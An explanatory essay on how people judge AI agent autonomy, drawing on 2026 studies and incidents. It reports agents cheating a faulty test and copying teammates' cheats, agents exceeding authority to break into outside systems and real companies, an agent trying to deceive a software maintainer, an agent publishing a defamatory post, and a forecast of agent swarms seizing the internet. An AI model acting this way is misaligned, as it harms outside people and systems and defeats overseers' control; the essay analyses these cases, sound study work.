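Some agents overstepped after an attacker's planted message told them to do something unauthorized or misled them about what they were allowed to do. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 tasks containing such messages with versions in which the agent faced only ordinary pressures, some of which came from the user's own wording or settings. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the malicious messages and 23.5% of runs with the ordinary pressures, so hidden attackers can't explain most of the problem.

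The one-in-five rate can't be applied to everyday tasks, because the researchers built the test tasks from cases that had already gone wrong, and these contain more temptation than a typical request. The researchers may also have missed some oversteps, since they counted only those they had listed in advance and gave each run just five minutes.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, scaffold, effort and subject area. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, but agents may also have asked more often in tasks where the limits of their authority were easier to notice.

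### How much people leave to agents

These tests show what agents do when they have room to act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much room people give them, and found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds per turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest turns grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

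New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in. Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by asking for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

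Anthropic analyzed a broader sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73% of the actions had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. A model classified the actions, and it may have had no information about some human checks. The data end in early 2026, and agents have become more capable since.

The same analysis scored actions for autonomy from 1 to 10. Routine system checks on a timer, like OpenClaw's, averaged 8.0, among the highest scores of any group of actions, although their average risk was only 1.1. These high scores show that nobody was directing the agent when it ran the checks, not that the agent had chosen what to work on. The checks and their schedule presumably came from whoever set up the software.

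People can make a similar mistake by counting steps. An agent that carries out 95% of a project's steps may still be pursuing a goal that is entirely its user's. In Anthropic's study of who makes the decisions in coding sessions, a novice's prompt led to about five actions on average, and an expert's led to about twelve. The study identified experts partly by how precisely they framed their directions, so longer runs of unattended work often followed from better human direction.

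But the longest runs, about 16 actions per prompt, came in sessions where Claude made most of the planning decisions. An observer who sees an agent take a dozen steps on its own can't tell from the number of steps whether it is carrying out a careful instruction or deciding what the project should be.

### Cheating learned from teammates

An agent's behavior can also depend on other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models.

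When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. If the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but if it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did. Vaid then added a line to the same cheat's label saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. So approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat after its approval was withdrawn, perhaps because it showed them a method that worked.

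The experimenter's wording had a large effect even without a teammate's example. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record did. The sentence was not a request to cheat, and the rule against cheating still applied. A person can therefore make an act much more likely without ordering it, and an investigator who searches the prompt only for an order would miss this influence.

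These agents disobeyed their instructions, which prohibited the cheat. But concluding that the model is inherently prone to cheating would be correspondence bias, since the same model rarely cheated alone. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had first seen an empty record). Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, so the tendency seems to have come mainly from the text in the model's context.

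The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so we don't know how often such a chain starts by itself or whether it would spread through other kinds of work.

### Three incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against outside systems or people. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes the OpenAI case. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had run its tests with an outside partner, and Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports what the models had been told. AISI described its own case in its *Incident Report*.

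| Whose test | What people assigned | What nobody ordered | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A benchmark of exploiting known software flaws, in an environment meant to be isolated | Breaking into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers | Exactly what the prompts allowed and forbade |
| Anthropic | A hacking exercise that the models were told was simulated and offline | Entering the systems of three real organizations | Why the models differed once there were signs that the targets were real |
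| AISI | A hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access | Trying to deceive a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code | How far the agent believed it was in a fictional test |

The Anthropic case is the easiest to mistake for rebellion. According to Axios, a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner had left the exercise connected to the internet. A model that attacks what it has been told is a practice target is doing the job it was given. But Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models behaved differently once evidence emerged that the targets were real. After that, the false description in the prompt does not fully explain what each model did.

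AISI's staff contributed to their incident too. They had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. They hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because they thought this unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But AISI found that the agent also went beyond those limits in other runs, where it had the instructions it needed.

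Comparing models helps show what the agents themselves contributed, and the choice of model clearly mattered. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs combined, though some of them may have lacked the skill to try.

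The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. This resembles what Vaid saw in teams. The nine runs with Mythos 5 therefore can't be counted as nine separate decisions to break the rules.

The incident is also relevant to the argument about apes. In 2025 researchers at AISI criticized blackmail tests for relying on elaborate fiction. A year later the institute reported that an agent had tried to deceive a real person without being specifically told to. This shows that such behavior isn't limited to invented stories, but it's still unclear what the agent thought it was doing, and a hard challenge with open internet access is still an unusual situation.

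These incidents don't establish a general rate. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs of a single challenge. Tarre reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found problems in six, or about one in 23,500. The two organizations tested under different conditions and looked for different things, so averaging their figures would be meaningless.

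### A human goal and an agent's means

People disagreed over whether "rogue" was the right word for OpenAI's agent. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, focused on the goal, telling Scientific American that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected to the means, telling the magazine that breaking into another firm's systems was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

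A person can start an AI agent's task without asking for everything the agent does. If a firm sends an employee to recover a debt and the employee burgles the debtor's house, the firm set the goal but didn't order the burglary. Zhang and colleagues draw on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, for the principle that someone who exceeds an assignment has broken its terms even if no harm follows.

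A person who gave an agent no improper orders may still have been able to foresee trouble. An expert quoted by Chan for the Associated Press said of the Anthropic incidents that people who give an AI a goal and let it decide how to achieve it shouldn't be surprised when it goes outside the scope they had in mind.

It also makes little sense to assign percentages of a break-in to the person and the agent when both were necessary. AISI's agent would have had no reason to approach the maintainer without the assigned challenge, and a different model given the same challenge might never have done so.

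Someone who sees only part of a run can mistake an agent's means for its goal. The activity AISI discovered lasted up to four days. The agent tried to get malicious code accepted as a step toward solving the challenge, but someone who saw only its messages to the maintainer would reasonably have said that this was its goal. In the blackmail scenario, too, the model in the published example tried to get the wipe canceled because it had connected the cancellation with business success.

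Nearly all of these cases are therefore medium autonomy on Carro and Lagnado's scale, though the blackmail without a stated goal is a possible exception. One way to look for real exceptions is to see what an agent does after it finishes its task. An agent with an aim of its own has a reason to keep deceiving people at that point, unlike one that deceived them only to complete the task. Zhang and colleagues made this check possible by letting their agents keep running after the agents had met the conditions for success.

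## Which risks perceived autonomy inflates and which it hides

An agent that breaks into a company's systems to finish a task does the same damage as one pursuing its own aim, but the two cases suggest different future harms. People's beliefs about an agent's autonomy may therefore affect which harms they prepare for.

Some of these harms are mundane, such as lost files, leaked passwords, biased decisions and lost jobs. Others are speculative, such as AI systems permanently escaping human control or killing people on a large scale. But what counts as speculative can change. Before the summer of 2026, many people would have called it speculative that agents under test might break into an outside company.

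### Three hypotheses

According to the distraction hypothesis, overattribution inflates speculative risks and hides mundane ones. A reader who mistakes a hostile manifesto for an agent's own idea thinks about revolt and doesn't ask whether the site stores its passwords safely. Versions of this worry predate today's agents. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts said stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues. One pointed out that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

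The trust hypothesis is nearly the opposite: people who think an agent can manage by itself give it more access and check it less, so they overlook both mundane and speculative risks.

The tool hypothesis is about people who attribute too little autonomy to agents. People who regard every agent as a tool look for bugs, bad instructions and criminal users. They miss signs that agents are choosing harmful means by themselves, and so underestimate the speculative risks.

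Each hypothesis predicts something different if people come to see agents as more autonomous.

| Hypothesis | Fear of losing control of AI | Concern about mundane harms | Checks on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Rises | Falls | Look for signs of revolt and neglect permissions |
| Trust | Falls | Falls | Become rarer |
| Tool | Rises | Changes little | Start to cover the agent's own choices |

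Under both the distraction and tool hypotheses, perceived autonomy makes people more afraid of losing control. The hypotheses differ on whether people have too much or too little of that fear, and on whether it displaces other concerns. Both could be right about different people. For example, the distraction hypothesis could be true of an anxious newspaper reader and the tool hypothesis of a complacent engineer.

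### Reading about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the distraction hypothesis in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ only in content. One group read five items about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

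In the first experiment, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. They then realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons one question about how likely each outcome was within ten years and another about how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked another 4,800 Americans all three questions.

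With 69 hypotheses registered in advance, some results were bound to look significant by chance, so the researchers also calculated adjusted significance levels. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed people's ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
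| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed (0.051) |
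| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

People who read about extinction took it somewhat more seriously, but they did not become consistently less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. If anything, they also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Every group, including the control group, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but rated the impact of the two about equally.

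Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment favors distraction. The larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction. A simple average of the two is a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. This kind of reading could therefore still have a small distraction effect, but a large one is not very plausible.

Hoes and Gilardi changed what people read about AI's dangers but did not change how autonomous people thought any system was. Someone can fear extinction because terrorists might use AI to design a virus, which involves no machine with aims of its own. It is also possible to believe that an agent on Moltbook chose its own religion and still not expect the agent to hurt anybody. An experiment on perceived autonomy would have to show everyone the same act, vary who seems to have decided on it, and then ask which risks deserve attention.

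The experiments also measured reactions to five short items in 2024, when few people had used an agent. Months of news about agents breaking into companies could have a different effect.

### Concern, attention and money

Someone can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses Hoes and Gilardi's result to argue that people should generally assume that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are false. Hoes said more cautiously, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

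Front pages, parliamentary time and budgets are limited. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, including $2 million on research into losing control of it. If the foundation responds to frightening news by raising that $2 million to $5 million within the same budget, other AI work loses $3 million. If donors also respond by raising the total budget to $15 million, other AI work gains $2 million. Either can happen without anyone becoming more or less concerned about bias. To find out which happens more often, researchers would need to compare budgets before and after a surge of alarm.

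*Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. That doesn't show that other subjects lost attention, because some of the officials involved might not otherwise have discussed AI at all.

Moltbook gives the distraction hypothesis some anecdotal support, since its manifestos alarmed many people while its database was exposing the agents' access keys. But reporters and security companies found the flaw within days, and they may have looked because of the publicity around the manifestos.

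### What Americans feared after the incidents

News of autonomous agents does not seem to have crowded out other fears about AI, even in the autumn of 2026, after several organizations had disclosed that agents under test had acted against outside systems or people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

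So most people were still thinking about the humans behind AI, even after weeks of headlines about rogue agents. But the question offered two ways of harming "humanity", so it can't show whether people had lost interest in smaller problems like leaked passwords. The result is evidence that people can fear for human survival without picturing a machine with its own goals.

Another question is a better measure of concern about mundane harms. Fifty-three percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from Quinnipiac's poll in March. The distraction hypothesis predicts that this share would fall after a summer of news about agents breaking into things. Other news, especially about jobs, may have offset such a fall, so the lack of change is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

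A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Respondents could support both because the poll didn't make them choose.

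One interviewee, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, was most worried about losing his job. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night. Losing a job is a mundane risk, but Theusch feared it because the trucks would need no driver. Perceived autonomy can therefore make some mundane risks more frightening, which none of the three hypotheses allows for.

Political loyalties also seem to influence these fears. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Liberals and conservatives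 have been exposed to the same agents, but they may have heard different accounts of the incidents. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI development may also have reassured some Republicans.

Polls like these show what people fear but not why. A respondent who wants AI kept under human control may believe that agents already set their own goals, or may not want companies to build agents that do.

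### More threatening or more trusted?

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* comes closer to testing perceived autonomy itself. Its four main experiments gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy increased perceived threat more than sentience did. Sentience did more to make people see a mind in the AI and care how others treated it. Averaged across all measures, sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did.

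This supports the prediction, shared by the distraction and tool hypotheses, that people find a system more threatening when they think it governs itself. But we can't tell from a general sense of threat which risks people consider most serious. A person who feels threatened by an autonomous AI might back up their files, campaign for a treaty, or do neither.

Sentience also made people see the AI as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience. An agent that writes about its feelings on Moltbook might therefore seem more independent than one that writes about spreadsheets, even if both follow equally strict prompts.

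Freire and colleagues warn that people may treat chatbots as friends or trusted experts, and that they act on AI systems' suggestions much as they would on a person's. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people made decisions and could revise them after seeing a language model's advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent followed its advice more. Those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotions, tended to follow it less.

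If that pattern extends to agents, the trust hypothesis holds only for some perceptions. Someone who sees an agent as a capable planner may let it work unsupervised, but someone who sees it as having moods may not. But the study found correlations, so it can't show that people took the model's advice because they saw it as intelligent. Advice is also easier to reject than an action that an agent has already carried out.

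Trust may also come before autonomy, the reverse of what the trust hypothesis suggests. Summer Yue and Claude Code's experienced users both seem to have trusted an agent because of its record and then given it more autonomy. Trust and autonomy would be correlated in a survey whichever came first. The experienced users also kept watching Claude Code closely, which the trust hypothesis wouldn't predict.

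Trust in a model's good character can also make people less careful, as when AISI's staff left out a rule against manipulating people. This is a clearer example of trust hiding a risk than Yue's case, because people could make this mistake without thinking the agents were especially autonomous.

Evidence for the tool hypothesis is harder to find, because the word "tool" doesn't reliably indicate what people believe. In the experiments by Longin and colleagues, people who called a driving assistant a tool still held it responsible for a crash. Freire and colleagues use "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some operational autonomy while people set its objectives and constraints. Someone who uses "tool" in that sense would still expect the system to make some choices alone. We also can't infer the belief from a bad decision. When OpenAI's staff advised that an alert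 in June 2026 didn't require stopping a run, they may have regarded the agents as mere tools, misjudged the alert, or wanted to finish the work.

### Two analysts and a deleted folder

People's beliefs about an agent's autonomy affect how they respond to an incident. Suppose a firm tells an agent to "free up space on the shared drive" and gives it permission to delete anything there. Overnight, the agent deletes a folder of client contracts. The firm asks two analysts what went wrong.

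The first analyst concludes that the agent has its own aims and was working against the firm. This analyst expects more sabotage wherever the agent can manage it, blames the model, and recommends replacing it. The second analyst blames the vague instruction and the broad permissions, and recommends giving agents precise instructions and access only to the folders they need.

Suppose the firm runs 1,000 such jobs a year and the following figures, invented for illustration, are the true numbers of harmful deletions.

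| Setup | Current model | Replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction, broad permissions | 20 | 16 |
| Precise instruction, narrow permissions | 4 | 1 |

Replacing the model prevents only 4 of the 20 deletions, because the replacement also misreads vague instructions, while improving the setup prevents 16. The first analyst treated an ordinary security problem as a rebellion. If the firm followed that analyst's advice, it would pay for a new model and its files would still be at nearly the same risk.

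The second analyst is right about most of the deletions but expects the better setup to prevent all of them. In the remaining four, the agent can't delete enough from its own folders, finds an administrator's password in an old file, and uses it. Nobody told it to use the password, and the replacement model does so only once. An analyst who had ruled out the model as a contributing cause wouldn't think to compare models.

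Those four cases are also likely to be more serious, because an administrator's password may give access to the backups too. Suppose an ordinary deletion costs $5,000 and one made with a stolen password costs $15,000.

| Response | Deletions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | $100,000 |
| Replace the model only | 16 | $80,000 |
| Improve the setup only | 4 | $60,000 |
| Do both | 1 | $15,000 |

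The second analyst's remedy cuts the number of deletions by four fifths but their total cost by only two fifths. The cases it leaves are also the most relevant to speculative risks, because they show an agent getting around a limit that people had set. The same model could do more damage if it had access to something more important than contracts.

The firm can test which analyst is closer to the truth by narrowing the agent's permissions. If the first analyst thinks the agent wants to destroy the firm's files, he should expect it to look for another way in and deletions to stay near 20, while the second analyst should expect no deletions. Four deletions would suggest that both had missed something.

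Matt Hartman, formerly a senior official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, suggests in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that companies monitor what agents do, limit their permissions and look for unusual behavior. The firm could do all this without settling the dispute first. Narrow permissions would prevent most of the ordinary deletions, and monitoring could catch an agent logging in as an administrator. Hartman accepts that such controls reduce capability and speed somewhat. At the firm, some jobs would stop until a person approved them.

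### The botnet forecast

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew a much larger inference from an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked, remotely controlled devices), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

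Amodei argues from the break-in at Hugging Face that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) summarizes METR's findings about the break-in. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through their unauthorized channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some ran experiments that risked their own test scores because the results might help the group. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he adds that capabilities are improving faster because AI now helps to build its successors.

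The argument therefore assumes that agents will continue to overstep as readily as they did in that test, that they will become able to seize a vast number of machines, and that they will be able to keep them. Security practitioners have disputed all three assumptions.

Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, points out that the agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers turned off. Ordinary customers don't get models set up this way, so the test may be poor evidence of what agents at work are willing to do. Amodei's side can reply that it wasn't a single event. Franzen reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier used an old German wiki to trade answers, leaving about 18,000 posts, and that researchers found at least ten more sites that OpenAI agents had used in similar ways. This is good evidence that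 the coordination wasn't a fluke, but weaker evidence about deployed agents, and posting to a wiki is very different from seizing computers.

Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the forecast "not a credible warning" and objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break into the machines, how the botnet would last, or how it would escape law enforcement.

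Past botnets suggest that a botnet can do serious harm without controlling anything close to the entire internet. According to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on the forecast, the Mirai malware of a decade ago infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. Four botnets that American, German and Canadian authorities acted against in March 2026 had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. This supports a fear of very costly attacks, but not the claim about "the entire internet".

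The practitioners make a strong case that an AI swarm is harder to keep running than a traditional botnet. Botnets cost their owners little to run, but a swarm needs models and computing power, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model can watch the swarm and cut it off. Attackers can avoid this by using open-source models, but must then pay for the computing themselves.

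Matt Tait, who used to work at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, goes further and says there is zero chance that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves out and run in the wild, because they need machines that exist almost only in data centers. His argument answers former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon's claim that a model would copy itself to thousands of other computers. It is less decisive against a botnet, whose hijacked cameras run only simple malware and can be controlled from elsewhere. A swarm of agents could command millions of cameras from the data center where it already runs. Its developer could still shut it down there if anyone noticed in time, unless the agents had found another data center to use.

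Whether the swarm has goals of its own matters most for predicting whether its botnet would persist. People had given the agents a benchmark to solve, and their devotion to the group appeared while they were working on it, though Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted collective" makes them sound like a group with a cause. Agents without aims of their own could still build a botnet if more computers would help with a task, but they would have less reason to keep it after the task ended. A botnet designed to persist suggests either a very long task or a goal that outlasts it, and the Hugging Face incident provides little evidence of such a goal.

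People who focus on a rogue swarm could also overlook a botnet that criminals run with AI agents. Hackers already use agents for extortion and surveillance, and Sabin reports that some moved to open-source models when Claude's safeguards hindered them. Amodei's first proposal, to give outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, might reveal dangerous agents inside those companies but would not directly stop such hackers. Slowing frontier AI development might help with both rogue agents and criminals, by delaying the capabilities that criminals eventually get.

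Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne argues, in effect, that such warnings are a distraction, telling Johnson that people are using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" when businesses should be hardening their systems. Yet Amodei's warning also led Anthropic to commit to admitting the evaluators, and within hours OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Evaluators with that kind of access could find a badly isolated test network as well as a disloyal swarm of agents.

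The Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that researchers increasingly find it plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. But Greg Notch of the security company Expel told Sabin that the idea of a malicious swarm was "far-fetched".

Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027. If no takeover happens by then, that won't refute the forecast, because Amodei predicted only what a swarm could do. A better test would give agents a sealed copy of a varied network, with defenders at work, and measure how many machines the agents could seize and how long they could hold them. Comparing a task that rewards holding the machines with one that doesn't would also show how much of the danger came from the goal people had set.

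## What helps observers judge autonomy better

The firm that lost its folder could test its analysts' theories because it ran the agent and could change the agent's permissions. Most people who hear about an agent have only a screenshot or a news story. Researchers have tried to help them by correcting their habits of judgment and showing them more of how a machine works. Some designers want to make the machine look less like a person.

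### Correcting habits of judgment

Learning how situations influence behavior doesn't seem to eliminate correspondence bias. *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* (Scopelliti, Min and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1974 study whose participants first read about experiments on situational pressure, such as Stanley Milgram's work on obedience. They then judged people who had followed an experimenter's orders to give someone electric shocks up to the highest voltage, and still attributed the obedience to bad character.

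Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Neglect of External Demands scale, that measures how prone a person is to the bias. High scorers were more likely to blame people for harmful accidents and to believe coerced confessions, and they made less allowance for a job's difficulty when evaluating someone's performance. The scale measures something distinct from intelligence, so intelligent people can also be prone to the bias.

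Making information about the situation easier to process reduced the bias among the people most prone to it. For an agent's post, that might mean putting a plain sentence beside the text, such as "the operator told this agent to answer critics without asking", instead of a link to several pages of configuration files.

This may not work as well for machines. Scopelliti and colleagues studied judgments of people and of investment funds. The fund results are encouraging, because an investor who credits a fund for gains that came from a rising market makes much the same mistake as a reader who credits an agent for behavior that came from its prompt. But when people read a plain statement that someone had assigned the robot Pepper its speech, it made no significant difference to what they thought Pepper believed.

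Training can also make people less likely to blame an agent for steps a person ordered, but more likely to miss steps the agent chose itself. Suppose a course tests people on 100 incidents, and the agent chose the harmful step in 50 of them while a person ordered it in the other 50. Before the course, people correctly identify 45 of the agent's choices but also blame the agent for 30 of the ordered steps. Afterwards, they identify only 25 of the agent's choices and wrongly blame it for 10 of the ordered steps. They make 20 fewer false alarms but 20 more misses, so they are right in 65 of the 100 cases both before and after. The course would have looked successful in a trial that included only ordered steps.

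### Showing people how the system works

In 2017, Wortham and colleagues showed participants how a robot decides what to do, but the participants still described the robot as thinking, much as Freire and colleagues would expect.

People can talk about a machine as if it had beliefs and goals, as they do about Dennett's chess program, without misunderstanding how it works, so it isn't clear that talking this way counts as a failure. To judge autonomy, people need to know who set the goal, which a display of a robot's decision process may not show.

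Telling people who is in control has had more effect, both on the credit they gave Robovie and on the blame they gave the user in the bank stories. In both cases the researchers vouched for the information, but a real operator may leave things out or make them up.

A log of the text that reached the model is better evidence than a copy of the persona file, because even an honest operator may not have the whole prompt. Agents on Moltbook also followed a checklist they downloaded from its server, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the site's instructions told them to "be the friend who shows up". An operator who published every file on the laptop could still leave out whatever the server had sent that day.

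The case of Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked, offers a little evidence about how context affects ordinary readers. On The Shamblog, he estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where somebody had linked directly to the agent's blog and not where people had read his account or the full discussion. But this is one man's impression of comments about himself, and people who shared the agent's post may have already agreed with it. The comments were also about who was right, not who decided to attack.

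### Interfaces that look less human

Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that chat windows encourage people to treat language models as human. The turn-taking, blinking dots and artificial pauses for "thinking" make using a model feel like texting a friend. In January 2026, Claude's opening page included a reminder that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes, but in the smallest type on the screen.

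Proposed interface designs range from "anti-anthropomorphism", which exposes how the system works, to "hyper-anthropomorphism", which exaggerates its human likeness until it becomes unsettling. Some are sketches, such as animations that illustrate what a model does while the user waits for an answer. Others already exist, including a boombox that houses a music-generating model and a feathered parrot that sits on the user's shoulder to suggest that the words are only imitation. The goal is for interfaces to reveal the training data, human labor and energy behind each answer.

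So and colleagues call their paper a "design provocation", and it is more useful for ideas to test than as evidence that those ideas work. The paper cites research suggesting that people rely on AI less uncritically when it gives them several responses. But someone can be suitably skeptical of an answer and still not know who chose an agent's goal.

For agents, some of these designs could lead people to underestimate autonomy. A parrot suggests that the system makes no choices, which would have misled observers about the agent that tried to trick a software maintainer in AISI's test. An interface that displays many components might also make the user seem less responsible, as happened when Carro and Lagnado split the AI in their bank story into two parts. Information about energy use doesn't explain why an agent wrote a particular post. A label stating who wrote the instructions, what started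 the run and whether anyone approved the result would be more relevant.

Rewording descriptions of agents seems less promising. Humanlike language made almost no difference in the largest experiment on news articles, and in the smaller Dr. A.I. study, readers' experience with AI mattered far more than the wording.

### Five things to ask for

A reader who wants to check a claim that an agent acted on its own can ask for the following:

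1. **The full prompt.** This includes the persona file, any default text that came with the software, and anything the agent fetched during the run. An order to do the act shows that a person set the goal, while a rule against it suggests that the agent went beyond its instructions.
2. **The trigger.** The run may have started with a message from the operator, a timer, or an event such as a reply from a stranger.
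3. **The permissions.** These determine what the agent could do without approval. It also helps to know who could have stopped it, and whether they were watching.
4. **The number of attempts.** Somebody may have picked the case from thousands of uneventful runs.
5. **What the same agent does when someone changes the prompt.** This is the best test of how much the prompt contributed.

The number of attempts is easy to overlook. If each of 100,000 agents has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing something outrageous this month, the chance that at least one of them does is

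1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

The resulting screenshot would be genuine, but it would be a very poor guide to what the other agents were doing.

Changing the prompt is more informative but harder for an outsider to do. Suppose an agent with its original persona file publishes an attack after 20 of 100 rejections, and the same agent with a neutral file does so after 2. The original file then accounts for most of the attacks. If both versions publish 20 attacks, the cause is more likely to be the model or some other part of the setup. One run of each version wouldn't be enough, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

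### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he closed a code contribution from Rathbun. The project required a human who understood each change, and he had set this task aside for beginners. Rathbun published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom". According to The Shamblog, Rathbun had researched his past contributions and presented made-up details as fact.

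In that first account, written before he knew anything about the operator, Shambaugh said there was probably no human telling the agent to do this. He later called human prompting "entirely possible". In his summary of the case, he still states as fact that the agent acted "autonomously", although the odds he gave after the operator came forward leave a one-in-four chance that it didn't.

The table applies the five requests to what he and the operator have published.

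| What to ask for | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | The persona file, the operator's description of the job, and a few short messages | Complete logs, and who wrote the combative lines |
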